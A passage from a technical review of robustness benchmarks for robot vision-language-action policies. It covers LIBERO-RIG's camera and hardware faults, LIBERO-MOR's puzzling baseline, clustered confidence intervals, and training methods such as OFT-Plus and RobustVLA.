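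The objection can explain why policies fail on masked images, but not why they succeed. It also poorly explains why OpenVLA-OFT lost 6 points with the target object masked but 81 with the interaction cues masked, since both kinds of mask are unfamiliar. The objection can also be raised against contradictory and ambiguous images, which show combinations that can't occur in a normal scene.

The objection is much weaker when the researchers change the real scene and leave the images alone. When they move the target, both cameras deliver sharp, current images that agree with each other. A policy that locates the bowl from the images should be able to handle a new position, but the contact records show that the hand often went to the distractor instead. Training on more positions might well fix this, in which case the narrow demonstrations are the cause, but the tested policy would still lack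 the ability to find the bowl.

Closed receptacles, inverted objects and deformed targets also appear in normal images, which avoids the problem of unfamiliar image faults, but each may require a movement that the policy never learned. The displaced target therefore gives the clearest evidence of weak visual grounding in LIBERO-VPro, because the contact records show where the hand went as well as whether the task failed.

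## Camera faults, other faults and what makes a test fair, October and November 2026

A policy may fail an altered test because the test itself is flawed. Turning a camera can move the target out of view, and changing the arm can make the task impossible. LIBERO-RIG, which alters the robot's hardware, includes checks for both problems. Its results also show how much testers underestimate uncertainty when they treat every episode as independent.

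### Eleven changes to the robot's setup

LIBERO-RIG keeps LIBERO's tasks, objects and goals and changes only the robot's equipment, as if someone had bumped a camera or moved the arm to another table. Cui and colleagues vary eleven factors, each at five severity levels:

- **Third-person camera:** its position, orientation and field of view.
- **Wrist camera:** the angle and position of its mount.
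- **Commands:** their direction, their strength and the rate at which the robot executes them.
- **Reported state:** random noise in the hand position and orientation that the policy receives.
- **Physical setup:** the position of the robot's base, the height of the table and the size of the gripper's rubber pads.

Ten factors apply to all four suites and table height applies to two, which gives 210 combinations of factor, level and suite. The researchers ran nine policies for 500 episodes per combination, but tested LingBot-VA only on LIBERO-Long. The total, including nominal runs, is 881,500 episodes.

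The other eight policies averaged 93.2% success in the nominal condition and 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% at levels 1 to 5. Cui and colleagues could rule out a loss of more than 5% of nominal success only at level 1, where the camera turns by 2 degrees or the base moves by 1 cm.

At level 3, moving the third-person camera did the most harm, reducing average success to 44.8%. At this level the camera moves about 20 degrees around the workspace, still pointing at it, and its distance changes by a factor of 1.2. Average success was 59.6% when the camera turned on the spot and 69.2% when the robot's base moved. The levels of different factors don't share a scale, so this order depends partly on the step sizes the researchers chose. The table shows success rates in percent for seven policies, averaged over all five levels.

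| Policy | Nominal | Camera moved | Camera turned | Wrist camera shifted | Commands rotated | Noisy hand position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 74.2 | 86.7 | 67.4 | 75.1 | 96.8 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.3 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 78.1 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6 | 59.0 | 70.1 | 73.0 | 67.3 | 96.4 |
| π0 | 91.9 | 57.5 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 91.2 |
| X-VLA | 97.6 | 29.5 | 32.9 | 82.3 | 96.8 | 92.7 |
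| MolmoAct | 84.5 | 21.5 | 35.3 | 75.8 | 50.7 | 84.5 |
| NORA | 83.8 | 11.6 | 24.9 | 84.0 | 46.0 | 83.8 |

Some scores are high because the fault is in an input that the policy doesn't use. NORA has no wrist camera, and neither NORA nor MolmoAct receives the reported hand position, so faults in those missing inputs can't affect them. π0.5 clearly uses its wrist camera. At level 5, its success averaged 19% with that camera twisted by 15 degrees and shifted by 3 cm, compared with 52% when the third-person camera moved by about 50 degrees. π0.5 also depended on its wrist camera in LIBERO-VPro's missing-camera tests.

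### Faults that the cameras can't show

Moving the third-person camera is an observable fault because the first image already looks different. The correct movement stays the same, but a policy that has learned which part of the image corresponds to which part of the table will now reach for the wrong place.

Rotated commands, which imitate a calibration error, are a latent fault. The policy can detect them only after the arm has moved, when the images show the hand somewhere unexpected.

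Suppose a policy aims straight at a bowl, moves the full distance, looks again and re-aims. If its commands are rotated by an angle $\theta$, the distance left after each move is $2\sin(\theta/2)$ times the distance before it. At 10 degrees (level 3), a 20 cm reach ends 3.5 cm from the bowl, and the next move ends 0.6 cm away. At 25 degrees (level 5), the first three moves end 8.7, 3.7 and 1.6 cm away. A policy that kept correcting from its images would therefore still reach the bowl, but more slowly. Average success was 75.2% at level 3 and 27.9% at level 5, so the policies corrected such errors only partly. Further training on altered images helped a version of OpenVLA-OFT cope with moved cameras but not with rotated commands.

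X-VLA is the exception, with 96.8% success. It outputs the position the hand should reach, while the other policies output a movement relative to the current position. If the hand drifts off course, the robot's controller keeps steering it towards the same goal, even if the network doesn't detect the drift. Cui and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because X-VLA's training and chunk length also differ from those of the others. The result also depends on how they apply the fault, which rotates the remaining path to the goal at every step but leaves the goal itself in place. A calibration error that misplaced the goal would be harder on X-VLA, since the controller would steer towards the wrong point.

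A latent fault can still harm performance through vision. When the robot executed 5 commands per second instead of 20, average success fell to 15.3%. Each command moved the arm several times as far, and OpenVLA-OFT's chunk of eight commands lasted 1.6 seconds instead of 0.4, so the policy overshot and took longer to detect it. Cui and colleagues tried two remedies to separate the effects of too little time and too few images. The table shows success at 5 commands per second as a percentage of each policy's nominal success.

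| Policy | No remedy | Four times as long to finish | New images at shorter intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 9.9 | 20.6 | 80.3 |
| π0.5 | 50.0 | 80.4 | 89.0 |

More frequent images helped both policies more than extra time did. They helped π0.5 less than the other policy because π0.5 normally executes only five commands before it gets a new image.

### Checking that the task is still possible

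Cui and colleagues fixed every perturbation before the main runs. A file lists the exact perturbation for each of a policy's 107,000 episodes, such as whether the camera moves left or right, and every policy gets the same list. This prevents testers from quietly adjusting the conditions after seeing the results and lets them compare two policies episode by episode.

To check whether the goal stayed in view, they replayed one human demonstration per task under every altered camera and examined every tenth frame. They counted an object as visible if it covered at least 15 pixels, and called an episode blind if any object that matters for the goal was visible in fewer than 5% of these frames. Of the 40,000 episodes with camera changes, 2,017 were blind. Usually the object was out of the picture or covered from the start, and the most common case was the basket in LIBERO-Object.

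Blind episodes make up 5% of the total, but their share is higher under the strongest changes. Most come from the top three levels of camera position and the top level of camera orientation. Those conditions contain 8,000 episodes, up to a quarter of which may be blind. The researchers publish a list of the blind episodes but don't remove them from the scores.

However, hidden goals don't explain the worst failures. On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT fell from 95% to 23% at level 4 of camera position, and none of those episodes was blind. The threshold for this check is only fifteen pixels, a patch of about four by four, so an object could pass and still be hard to recognise. But Cosmos Policy succeeded in 68% of the same 500 episodes and π0.5 in 61%, which is better evidence that the images were good enough.

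The researchers also withdrew an earlier claim that success in blind episodes was a sign of memorisation. Only the third-person camera had lost its view of the goal in those episodes. The wrist camera still worked normally and could have guided the hand.

Camera changes don't affect a task's physics, but rotating the robot's commands might make the task physically impossible. To check, Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations with every command turned the opposite way, so that the two rotations cancelled. These replays succeeded 93% to 107% as often as normal ones. There were only 20 replays per suite, and a difference of one success on LIBERO-Long, where 14 normally succeed, accounts for either end of that range. The tasks are therefore possible for a controller that is given the angle, but the policy has to infer it from its observations.

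When the researchers replayed recorded commands at a new control rate without checking where the arm went, even mild rate changes wrongly appeared to make the tasks impossible. Small differences in how far each command moved the arm had presumably added up because nothing corrected them. The researchers then wrote a controller that follows the demonstrated path and reads the arm's true position at every step, and used it to test changes in control rate, base position and table height.

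If this controller succeeds, the task is possible, but its failure is only weak evidence that the task is impossible. It passed 50 of 80 checks. In 29 of the 30 it failed, at least one policy reached 30% or more of its nominal success. In the remaining check, four policies had 20 successes in total. Most of the controller's failures came from LIBERO-Goal, where it succeeded at most 68% of the time even at level 1, although every policy there succeeded at least 83% of the time.

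Cui and colleagues at first excluded the conditions that the controller couldn't solve. This raised the scores, especially for the less robust policies, and removed some of the most informative conditions. In one of these, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 2% of episodes and π0.5 in 32%. They therefore restored all 210 conditions. LIBERO-Occ, by contrast, filters its scenes by replaying the original demonstration, so it may leave out obstructions that a policy could work around.

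The researchers excluded one solvable fault from the benchmark, a 400-millisecond delay on every command, which reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success from 97% to 1% in a trial run. Software outside the policy can remove this fault by waiting for the arm to settle before requesting new actions, so they decided that it tests that software rather than the policy. This is a fine distinction, because recalibrating the arm would also remove rotated commands. But recalibration requires someone to notice and measure the error, while waiting works without any knowledge of the delay. Waiting works only because objects in LIBERO stay still in the meantime.

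### LIBERO-MOR and an unexplained loss

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of fault with fewer checks. It applies 22 perturbations, each at three severity levels, to the images, the instruction, proprioception, the commands and the scene. Seven policies attempt each of LIBERO's 40 tasks five times at every severity level of every perturbation. With 200 unaltered ("clean") runs per policy, the total is 93,800 rollouts. The main measure is the success rate under perturbation divided by the clean success rate.

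By this measure, the policies kept between 50% and 65% of their clean success overall. Covering part of the image did the most harm of the 22 perturbations, leaving 32.7% of clean success on average. Motion blur left 45.9% on average, ranging from 2.3% for UniVLA to 68.6% for TBD-VLA. The table shows absolute success rates in percent for five policies. The last three columns give the mild, medium and strong settings, in that order.

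| Policy | Clean | Faint image noise | Motion blur | Part of image covered | Camera moved and turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 74.0 | 65.0 / 34.5 / 0.5 | 62.0 / 45.0 / 21.5 | 68.5 / 46.0 / 31.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 64.5 | 56.0 / 26.5 / 2.0 | 41.5 / 17.5 / 7.5 | 58.5 / 43.0 / 29.5 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 65.5 | 65.5 / 66.5 / 64.5 | 52.0 / 42.0 / 19.0 | 66.5 / 62.5 / 49.5 |
| GR00T | 95.0 | 66.0 | 63.0 / 63.5 / 53.0 | 57.0 / 41.5 / 20.5 | 63.0 / 46.0 / 29.0 |
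| UniVLA | 79.0 | 57.0 | 4.0 / 0.5 / 1.0 | 28.0 / 18.0 / 8.0 | 46.0 / 28.0 / 24.5 |

The second column of results is hard to believe. The faint noise is barely visible, with a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness range, yet it appears to lower these policies' scores by 22 to 30 points. Making the noise five times as strong lowered π0.5's score by only another 4 points. Saving the images as high-quality JPEG files and changing the light by 10% also left π0.5 at about 74%. Something other than the images must have changed between the clean and the perturbed runs.

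The time limit is one possible cause. Chen and colleagues report a limit of 220 steps for all four suites, which is normal for LIBERO-Spatial but far too short for LIBERO-Long. According to the documentation of LeRobot, a software library for robot learning, the longest demonstrations take 193 steps on Spatial, 254 on Object, 270 on Goal and 505 on Long. RLinf's *LIBERO Evaluation*, a guide to another library, treats the length of the longest demonstration as the minimum limit. *ELMO* and *WorldFailBench* (2026) use the conventional 520 steps on Long, and *MiniWAM* (2026) uses 700.

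π0.5's 97% clean success means six failures in 200 runs, so it must have completed at least 44 of the 50 runs on the long suite. It is unlikely to have done so in 220 steps, which suggests that the clean runs had more time. If the perturbed runs did have the short limit, and every long task failed as a result, success couldn't have exceeded 75%. This would fit π0.5's results well, because it scored no more than 76% in any of the 22 mild settings.

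But one result contradicts this explanation. With one, three and five unrelated objects added to the table, π0.5 succeeded in 75.5%, 82.0% and 93.0% of runs. The last figure requires at least 36 successes in 50 runs on the long suite. It is also odd that success rose as objects were added. The paper doesn't report success rates by suite or limits for individual runs, so its tables can't settle what happened. According to its notes, the perturbed runs of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT carry the identifier of an older version of the test list. That may be harmless, and it can't explain why the other policies show the same loss.

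Whatever the cause, it affects every ratio, because they all have the same clean success rate in the denominator. π0.5 leads the published ranking with 65%, followed by TBD-VLA with 62% and GR00T with 60%. If the score under faint noise were the reference instead, π0.5 would keep 85% of its success, GR00T 87% and TBD-VLA 91%. These percentages are too uncertain to replace the published ranking, since each reference comes from only 200 runs, but they show that π0.5's lead depends on the clean baseline.

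Comparisons among the perturbed runs are safer. Strong motion blur reduced the success rates of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT to almost zero but hardly affected TBD-VLA. UniVLA failed almost completely even with mild blur. This agrees with LIBERO-Plus, where UniVLA succeeded in only 25% of tasks under a set of image faults that included motion blur and defocus.

The results for covered images are harder to interpret. The mask is a random shape over 10%, 20% or 40% of the image, and Chen and colleagues don't report checking whether the target remained visible. LIBERO-VPro found that hiding the target did little harm and hiding the gripper did a lot, so it matters what the random shape covered.

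### Noise in the reported hand position

LIBERO-RIG and LIBERO-MOR both add random noise to the reported position and orientation of the hand. In LIBERO-RIG this cost the policies nothing on average at level 3, where they scored 93.1% against a nominal 93.2%. In LIBERO-MOR they kept only 39.1% of their clean success. Two policies appear in both benchmarks:

| Benchmark and setting | Noise | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | π0.5 (%) |
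|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-RIG, nominal | None | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| LIBERO-RIG, strongest | 5 cm, 8° | 94.7 | 96.8 |
| LIBERO-MOR, clean | None | 92.5 | 97.0 |
| LIBERO-MOR, mildest | 1 cm, 5° | 52.0 | 68.5 |
| LIBERO-MOR, strongest | 5 cm, 15° | 11.5 | 31.0 |

Stronger noise can't explain the difference, because LIBERO-MOR's mildest setting has less position and orientation noise than LIBERO-RIG's strongest. The unexplained loss in LIBERO-MOR's perturbed runs accounts for some of it, but π0.5 still fell from 74% under faint image noise to 31% here.

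A more likely reason is that the noise entered the robot at different points. Cui and colleagues corrupted only the position reported to the policy, while the controller that moves the arm kept the true position. They then added the same noise to the controller's estimate for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial, with 100 episodes per setting. At 1 cm of noise, success was 97% with noise in the reported position and 89% with noise in the controller's estimate. At 2 cm, the rates were 96% and 47%. Noise that reaches the controller pushes the arm off course, so the policy has to cope with real movement errors.

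The noise in Chen and colleagues' tests may have affected more than the policy's input, although they describe it as affecting only that. Their table of settings lists the noise as a change to the robot's "state", but missing proprioception as a fault of the "sensor". Three of their policies also did no worse when zeros replaced all the proprioception than when a tenth of the readings were out of date. These policies scored 70.5% (π0.5), 64.5% (GR00T) and 55.0% (UniVLA) with zeros, but 31.0%, 16.5% and 11.0% with strong noise in the hand's position.

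False values can do more harm than missing ones, just as frozen images did more harm than black ones. This probably doesn't explain the π0.5 result, because in LIBERO-RIG, noise in the reported hand position changed the policy's first action no more than its own randomness did. Unless the two groups used differently trained copies of π0.5, the noise in LIBERO-MOR probably reached something besides the policy's input. The 39.1% figure is therefore poor evidence that policies depend on the reported hand position.

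LIBERO-RIG's result has limits too. Its average includes two policies that never receive the report. X-VLA, which needs the hand's position to plan where to go, lost 20 points under the strongest noise. The noise was not added to the gripper reading, so the result doesn't conflict with the ReViP experiment, in which a misleading gripper reading made π0 continue without the cup.

### What 168,000 episodes can show

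LIBERO-RIG's average of 76.7% at level 3 comes from 168,000 episodes of only 40 tasks, and episodes of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. With the task as the unit, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74.2% to 78.9%. This is about twelve times as wide as the interval would be if all episodes were independent (76.5% to 76.9%).

To calculate the wider interval, Cui and colleagues drew ten tasks at random from each suite, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average using all the episodes of each drawn task. They did this 5,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting averages.

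Even a weak correlation has a large effect when each task has many episodes. With $m$ episodes per task and a correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes, clustering multiplies the variance by roughly

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With $m$ at 4,200, a correlation of only about 0.03 makes the variance about 140 times as large and the interval twelve times as wide. The 168,000 episodes then determine the average about as precisely as 1,200 independent ones would.

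The narrow interval is suitable for how these policies perform on these 40 tasks. Claims about a policy's robustness usually extend to other tasks of the same kind, and for those the wide interval is the right one. Even the wide interval is approximate, because ten tasks per suite are few for this method. LIBERO-VPro and LIBERO-MOR use the same 40 tasks, so their averages probably have a similar uncertainty, and running more episodes per task would barely reduce it.

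The choice of tasks can also change which policy ranks first. At severity level 3, π0.5 had the highest success in all four suites. It stayed first in every redrawn set of tasks on Spatial and Object and in 99% of those on Goal, but in only 65% on Long, where statistical tests couldn't distinguish it from five other policies. The ranking also changed with severity, and at level 4 Cosmos Policy was first on Object and Long.

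Comparisons between policies are more precise than their average scores if every policy faces the same tasks, because a hard task lowers all the scores. Drawing the tasks separately for each policy would have reduced π0.5's share of first places on Goal from 99% to 83%.

The same reasoning explains why a small difference between two faults can be more certain than a large one. At level 3, wrong command strength and noise in the reported hand position differ by only 2.3 points, but the difference is consistent and statistically clear. Turning the camera and changing the control rate differ by 19 points, but that difference is not statistically clear because it varies widely from policy to policy. The new control rate made Cosmos Policy collapse and barely affected most of the others.

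### Whether the unaltered benchmarks measure skill

In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied four checks to the unaltered versions of five simulated benchmarks: LIBERO, SIMPLER, CALVIN (chains of five tabletop tasks), RoboCasa (kitchen tasks) and RoboTwin 2.0 (two-armed tasks). They are not the group that created MAIL-Bench.

They first checked whether a policy could score well without the abilities the benchmark supposedly measures. They trained a network of 90 million parameters that had no earlier robot training and could not read instructions, so it received a separate learned code for each task. On LIBERO it scored 99.0% on Spatial, 100.0% on Object, 98.8% on Goal and 92.4% on Long. The first three scores were within one point of the best published results. On RoboCasa it scored only 18.8%, compared with a best result of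 79.2%.

The LIBERO scores are somewhat inflated, since the researchers tuned the network for each suite and reported the best of several checkpoints. Even so, they show that a policy can score high on LIBERO without understanding language or having broad training, as Wang's memory-based policy also showed. The scores aren't evidence that the large policies lack these abilities, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim this.

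The second check was whether published records are real improvements. Most papers give only an average, but whether a gain is significant depends on which episodes each policy failed. Suppose an old policy fails 15 of 500 episodes and a new one fails 10. If $b$ is the number of episodes that only the new policy completes and $c$ the number that only the old one completes, a simple version of the test is

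$$Z\approx\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

and the gain is significant at the 5% level if $Z$ exceeds 1.64. If the new policy's ten failures are all among the old one's 15, then $b=5$, $c=0$ and $Z=2.2$. If the two policies failed in entirely different episodes, then $b=15$, $c=10$ and $Z=1.0$. The scores of 97% and 98% are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the gain is significant.

Jiang and colleagues calculated when a gain would be statistically significant regardless of which episodes failed. On LIBERO, 19.8% of the claimed records passed this test, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. The other LIBERO claims may still be true, but judging many of them would require the outcomes of individual episodes. The test also treats the benchmark's tasks as fixed, so even a gain that passes might not carry over to other tasks.

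The third check tested whether policies had become too specialised in a benchmark's test conditions. On LIBERO, the researchers drew new starting positions from the same small regions and ran 10,000 rollouts for each of three policies. Success changed by at most 0.62 points, which confirms *HINT-WAM*'s finding that policies haven't memorised the particular test placements.

The result was different on CALVIN. Its demonstrations start the blocks in a range of positions, but its standard test always starts them in the same positions. When the researchers drew new starting positions from the training range, X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks out of five to 3.14, and the averages of two older policies fell by 0.75 and 0.50.

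One of their tests on SIMPLER is more relevant to visual grounding. The task is to stack one block on another, and they put the target block on a support instead of on the table. Two of the best policies then did much worse. SIMPLER has a single fixed camera, which makes a raised block hard to distinguish from one farther away, so the policies may be relying on a spatial prior for height, acting as if every block is on the table.

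The fourth check concerned training data that is too close to the test. SIMPLER allows any training data, and X-VLA completed 92 of its 96 test episodes after broad training on real and simulated robots. A set of small networks, one per task, completed 91 after training on demonstrations recorded in simulation under conditions very close to those of the test. It is therefore impossible to determine from the score alone whether a policy was trained broadly or on data close to the test.

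Jiang and colleagues regard their third check as different in kind from LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus. Their new block positions all lie within the training range, so a policy that has learned the task should handle them. The two older benchmarks go beyond that range, so a drop in performance on them may show weak generalisation instead of excessive specialisation. LIBERO-RIG also goes beyond the training range, because none of the standard demonstrations shows the scene from a moved camera. It is therefore a poor test of whether a policy has learned its training tasks, but a fair test of a claim that the policy will work on someone else's robot.

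## Training on the perturbations: what improves and what does not

The standard LIBERO demonstrations show each task from one camera position, and training on more varied recordings raises robustness scores considerably. The policy may have become better at handling unfamiliar conditions in general, or it may only have been trained on the kinds of change in the test.

### Practice on LIBERO-Plus

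Fei and colleagues also used their test-generating program to produce training data. They replayed the actions from LIBERO's original demonstrations in altered scenes and kept the recordings in which the task still succeeded, more than 20,000 in total. They then used these recordings to further train the version of OpenVLA-OFT that had learned all four suites together. The table shows its success rates, in percent, on the benchmark's 10,030 tasks before and after this training.

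| Change | Before | After | In the new training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6 | 92.8 | Yes, at angles 5° from those in the test |
| Noise | 78.6 | 89.3 | Yes, with other settings |
| Layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | Added objects only, no moved targets |
| Arm | 21.7 | 30.3 | No |
| Wording | 81.0 | 85.8 | Yes, with other rewordings |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | Yes, with other textures |
| Light | 92.7 | 94.9 | Yes, with other settings |
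| All tasks | 67.9 | 79.5 | – |

Only 16% of the tasks involve a moved camera, but they account for half of the rise in the total.

The test variations that Fei and colleagues describe as unseen are new only in a narrow sense. Their exact textures and camera angles differ from those in training, but most of the kinds of change are the same. A 5-degree difference in camera angle is also small. In LIBERO-RIG, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in about 94% of episodes when the third-person camera moved 5 degrees around the workspace, although it had never trained with a moved camera. Training on a view 5 degrees from the test view is therefore almost the same as training on the test view.

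The arm's starting pose is a better test of general improvement because the new data didn't vary it. Success with changed starting poses rose by 8.6 points, but this is weak evidence. The versions of OpenVLA-OFT trained on one suite at a time already scored 31.9% without any varied data. The comparison also doesn't include a policy given the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations, so some of the gain may come from the extra training alone.

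Training data made by replaying recorded actions can't include examples of reaching somewhere new. If the bowl moves, the recorded movement still ends at its old position, so Fei and colleagues left out moved targets. Their policy learned to make familiar movements from more viewpoints, in more kinds of light and among more objects.

### The same policy on another benchmark

Cui and colleagues ran the further-trained policy, which they call OFT-Plus, on LIBERO-RIG's hardware faults and compared it with the four-suite version of OpenVLA-OFT. The two are almost equal in the nominal condition, at 97.0% and 96.6%. The next table shows success rates in percent, averaged over five severity levels.

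| Fault | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-person camera moved | 59.0 | 78.7 | +19.7 |
| Third-person camera turned | 70.1 | 86.7 | +16.6 |
| Third-person field of view | 87.4 | 92.2 | +4.8 |
| Wrist camera shifted | 73.0 | 72.3 | −0.7 |
| Robot base moved | 58.9 | 60.8 | +1.9 |
| Table height changed | 80.3 | 78.5 | −1.8 |
| Commands rotated | 67.3 | 66.3 | −1.0 |
| Command strength changed | 91.0 | 91.1 | +0.1 |
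| Control rate changed | 66.1 | 65.3 | −0.8 |
| Noisy hand position | 96.4 | 96.8 | +0.4 |
| Gripper pads changed | 87.2 | 87.4 | +0.2 |

The camera gains also appear at camera positions chosen by a different group, so they are not specific to LIBERO-Plus. With the camera moved 50 degrees, OFT-Plus succeeded in 58% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 28%.

The gain on LIBERO-RIG is only about half as large as on LIBERO-Plus. With a moved camera, OpenVLA-OFT scored about the same on both benchmarks (55.6% on LIBERO-Plus and 59.0% on LIBERO-RIG), while OFT-Plus scored 92.8% on LIBERO-Plus and 78.7% on LIBERO-RIG. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks mix small and large changes differently, and LIBERO-RIG's strongest camera changes sometimes hide the goal. Still, it suggests that the 92.8% overstates how well OFT-Plus would cope with someone else's camera setup.

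The wrist camera result is the clearest evidence against a general ability to infer camera position from the image. A policy with that ability should have improved at least somewhat when the wrist camera shifted, but OFT-Plus, whose training data never varied that camera, did not improve.

Cui and colleagues conclude that visual training doesn't help with faults that leave the images unchanged. Their results support a broader conclusion, because OFT-Plus also gained almost nothing from its training when the robot's base or the table moved, though both faults are visible. These faults also require a different arm movement, which replayed demonstrations can't supply. Whether training helps therefore depends on whether the policy practised the fault, as Cui and colleagues say in their appendix, and not on whether the fault is visible. The small gain for field of view fits this, since moving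 a camera back makes the scene smaller in the image, much as a wider lens does.

Training on varied camera setups can also hurt performance elsewhere. In a pilot experiment, Cui and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations replayed under random camera setups. They measured the share of nominal success the policy kept under each of eight kinds of fault, and averaged these shares for an overall score. Camera scores rose to 0.95 or more on Spatial and Object, which had supplied the replayed demonstrations, but success on the unaltered long tasks fell to 69%. A second mixture with more long tasks brought that back to 85% but lost most of the camera gains. The two versions scored 0.76 and about 0.71 overall, below the original policy's 0.79. OFT-Plus kept its nominal success, so a better mixture of data can avoid the drop on unaltered tasks.

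### RobustVLA: choosing the most harmful perturbation

Fei and colleagues fixed the amount of each kind of variation in advance. Guo, Wu and colleagues instead used a training procedure that selects the perturbations needing the most practice. They described it in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, the ICLR 2026 version of the RobustVLA paper. They first tested existing policies under 17 perturbations of the actions, instructions, environment and observations. Perturbing the actions did the most harm. Policies designed to resist visual changes were no more robust to the other kinds, which agrees with the OFT-Plus results.

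Their training method starts from flow matching, the procedure by which π0 learns to produce actions. The trainer blends a recorded action chunk $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in proportion $\tau$, giving $x_\tau=(1-\tau)a+\tau\epsilon$. The network $v_\theta$ receives this blend with the observation $o$ and instruction $\ell$, and learns the direction from the action to the noise:

$$L(a;o,\ell)=\lVert v_\theta(x_\tau,\tau,o,\ell)-(\epsilon-a)\rVert^2 .$$

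At run time, the policy starts from pure noise and follows this direction backwards until it reaches an action.

RobustVLA's first addition concerns the output. For each recorded chunk, the trainer looks for the small disturbance $\delta$ that makes the network's error largest, and trains on that case. In outline,

$$L_{\text{out}}=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\eta}L(a+\delta;o,\ell),$$

where $\eta$ limits the size of the disturbance. Guo and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, which uses deliberately difficult examples, and to label smoothing, which stops a network from treating one exact answer as the only correct one. The training uses only recorded data, so the policy still doesn't see the states that a disturbed action would have led to.

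The second addition concerns the input. The trainer alters the image or the instruction in a way that leaves the task the same, and penalises any change in the policy's actions:

$$L_{\text{in}}=\lVert\pi(o',\ell')-\pi(o,\ell)\rVert^2 .$$

This training signal is the square of the quantity that open-loop perturbation tests measure. It is suitable for blurred images or paraphrased instructions, but not for scenes in which a bowl has been moved.

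The last step decides which perturbation to practise next. Guo and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. They use an upper confidence bound rule, whose standard form picks the perturbation $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar h_i+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar h_i$ is the average harm it has done so far, $n_i$ is how often the trainer has tried it, $n$ is the number of trials in total and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours perturbations with few trials. Suppose that after 100 trials, blur has an average harm of 0.30 from 50 trials and fog has 0.25 from five. With $c=0.2$, blur gets 0.36 and fog gets 0.44, so the trainer tries fog next, in case the first five trials underestimated it.

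On LIBERO, RobustVLA raised average success over the 17 perturbations by 12.6 percentage points with π0 and by 10.4 points with OpenVLA. It also gained 10.4 points when several perturbations occurred together. These results show that the method works on the listed perturbations, but not whether it would help with others.

Guo and colleagues also tested it on a real FR5 arm under four types of perturbation. With 25 demonstrations, its success rate was 65.6 percentage points above π0's, so π0 succeeded in at most 34.4% of attempts. The lead shrank to 30 points when both had plenty of demonstrations. Part of the larger lead may therefore come from learning the task with little data rather than from resisting the perturbations.

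BYOVLA edits the camera image at run time to remove irrelevant details that might affect the robot's actions, so the policy needs no retraining. However, it relies on external language models, and Guo and colleagues report that RobustVLA runs 50.6 times faster. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* measured 59 milliseconds per call for π0.5. A system 50 times slower would take about three seconds, long enough for an object to slip away before the next action. Editing images also can't correct a fault in the robot's commands.

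### Scores in autumn 2026

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* ran six released models on the full LIBERO-Plus benchmark three times each. Its robustness score gives equal weight to six kinds of change and leaves out reworded instructions. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Model | Unaltered LIBERO | Robustness score | Camera | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPI (π0.5) | 96.5 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 75.1 |
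| Cosmos Policy | 97.6 | 80.5 | 72.7 | 52.6 |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9 | 78.8 | 57.0 | 68.4 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9 | 75.1 | 64.4 | 38.4 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1 | 73.9 | 40.2 | 55.6 |
| FastWAM | 96.6 | 70.7 | 44.7 | 72.0 |

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 ranks first of the six models on the unaltered tasks but fifth for robustness, while OpenPI ranks last on the unaltered tasks and first for robustness. The unaltered scores differ by 1.6 points and the robustness scores by 14.6. The researchers still list the Xiaomi and Cosmos results as awaiting verification. Among the three models whose runs they consider faithful to the official protocol (OpenPI, GR00T and FastWAM), OpenPI also has the lowest unaltered score and the highest robustness score. The rank correlation between the two scores across all six models is −0.37, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

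*ΔWAM* (2026) reports a higher total, 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, against 85.7% for π0.5, the next best in its comparison. The paper describes a world-action model that predicts how the scene will differ from the current image. The model's training puts extra weight on the differences that depend on the robot's own actions. In the paper's ablation, this weighting accounts for 8.8 points of the total.

That total is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. The model's seven category results range from 58.4% for layout to 96.4% for noise, with camera at 60.9%, and their unweighted average is 83.4%. Weighting them by the number of LIBERO-Plus tasks in each category gives 82.8%, which would put ΔWAM behind π0.5. The same calculation for π0.5 comes within 0.1 points of its published total. Either the ΔWAM evaluation used a different mix of tasks or one of the figures is wrong.

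### Why published scores are hard to compare

The same policy can have very different LIBERO-Plus scores in different papers. Fei and colleagues measured 53.6% for π0, and *ΔWAM* lists that figure beside a rerun that reached 69.4%. Most of the difference comes from two categories. π0's score with a moved camera was 13.8% in the first measurement and 61.0% in the rerun, and its score with a changed arm pose was 6.0% and then 40.8%. A new method that scored 68% would look much better than π0 if compared with the first figure, and slightly worse if compared with the second.

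FastWAM's score varies even more, from 51.5% in *ΔWAM* to 55.3% in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and 70.7% in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*. The last figure leaves out reworded instructions, but that explains almost none of the difference, since including them would lower the figure by only about half a point.

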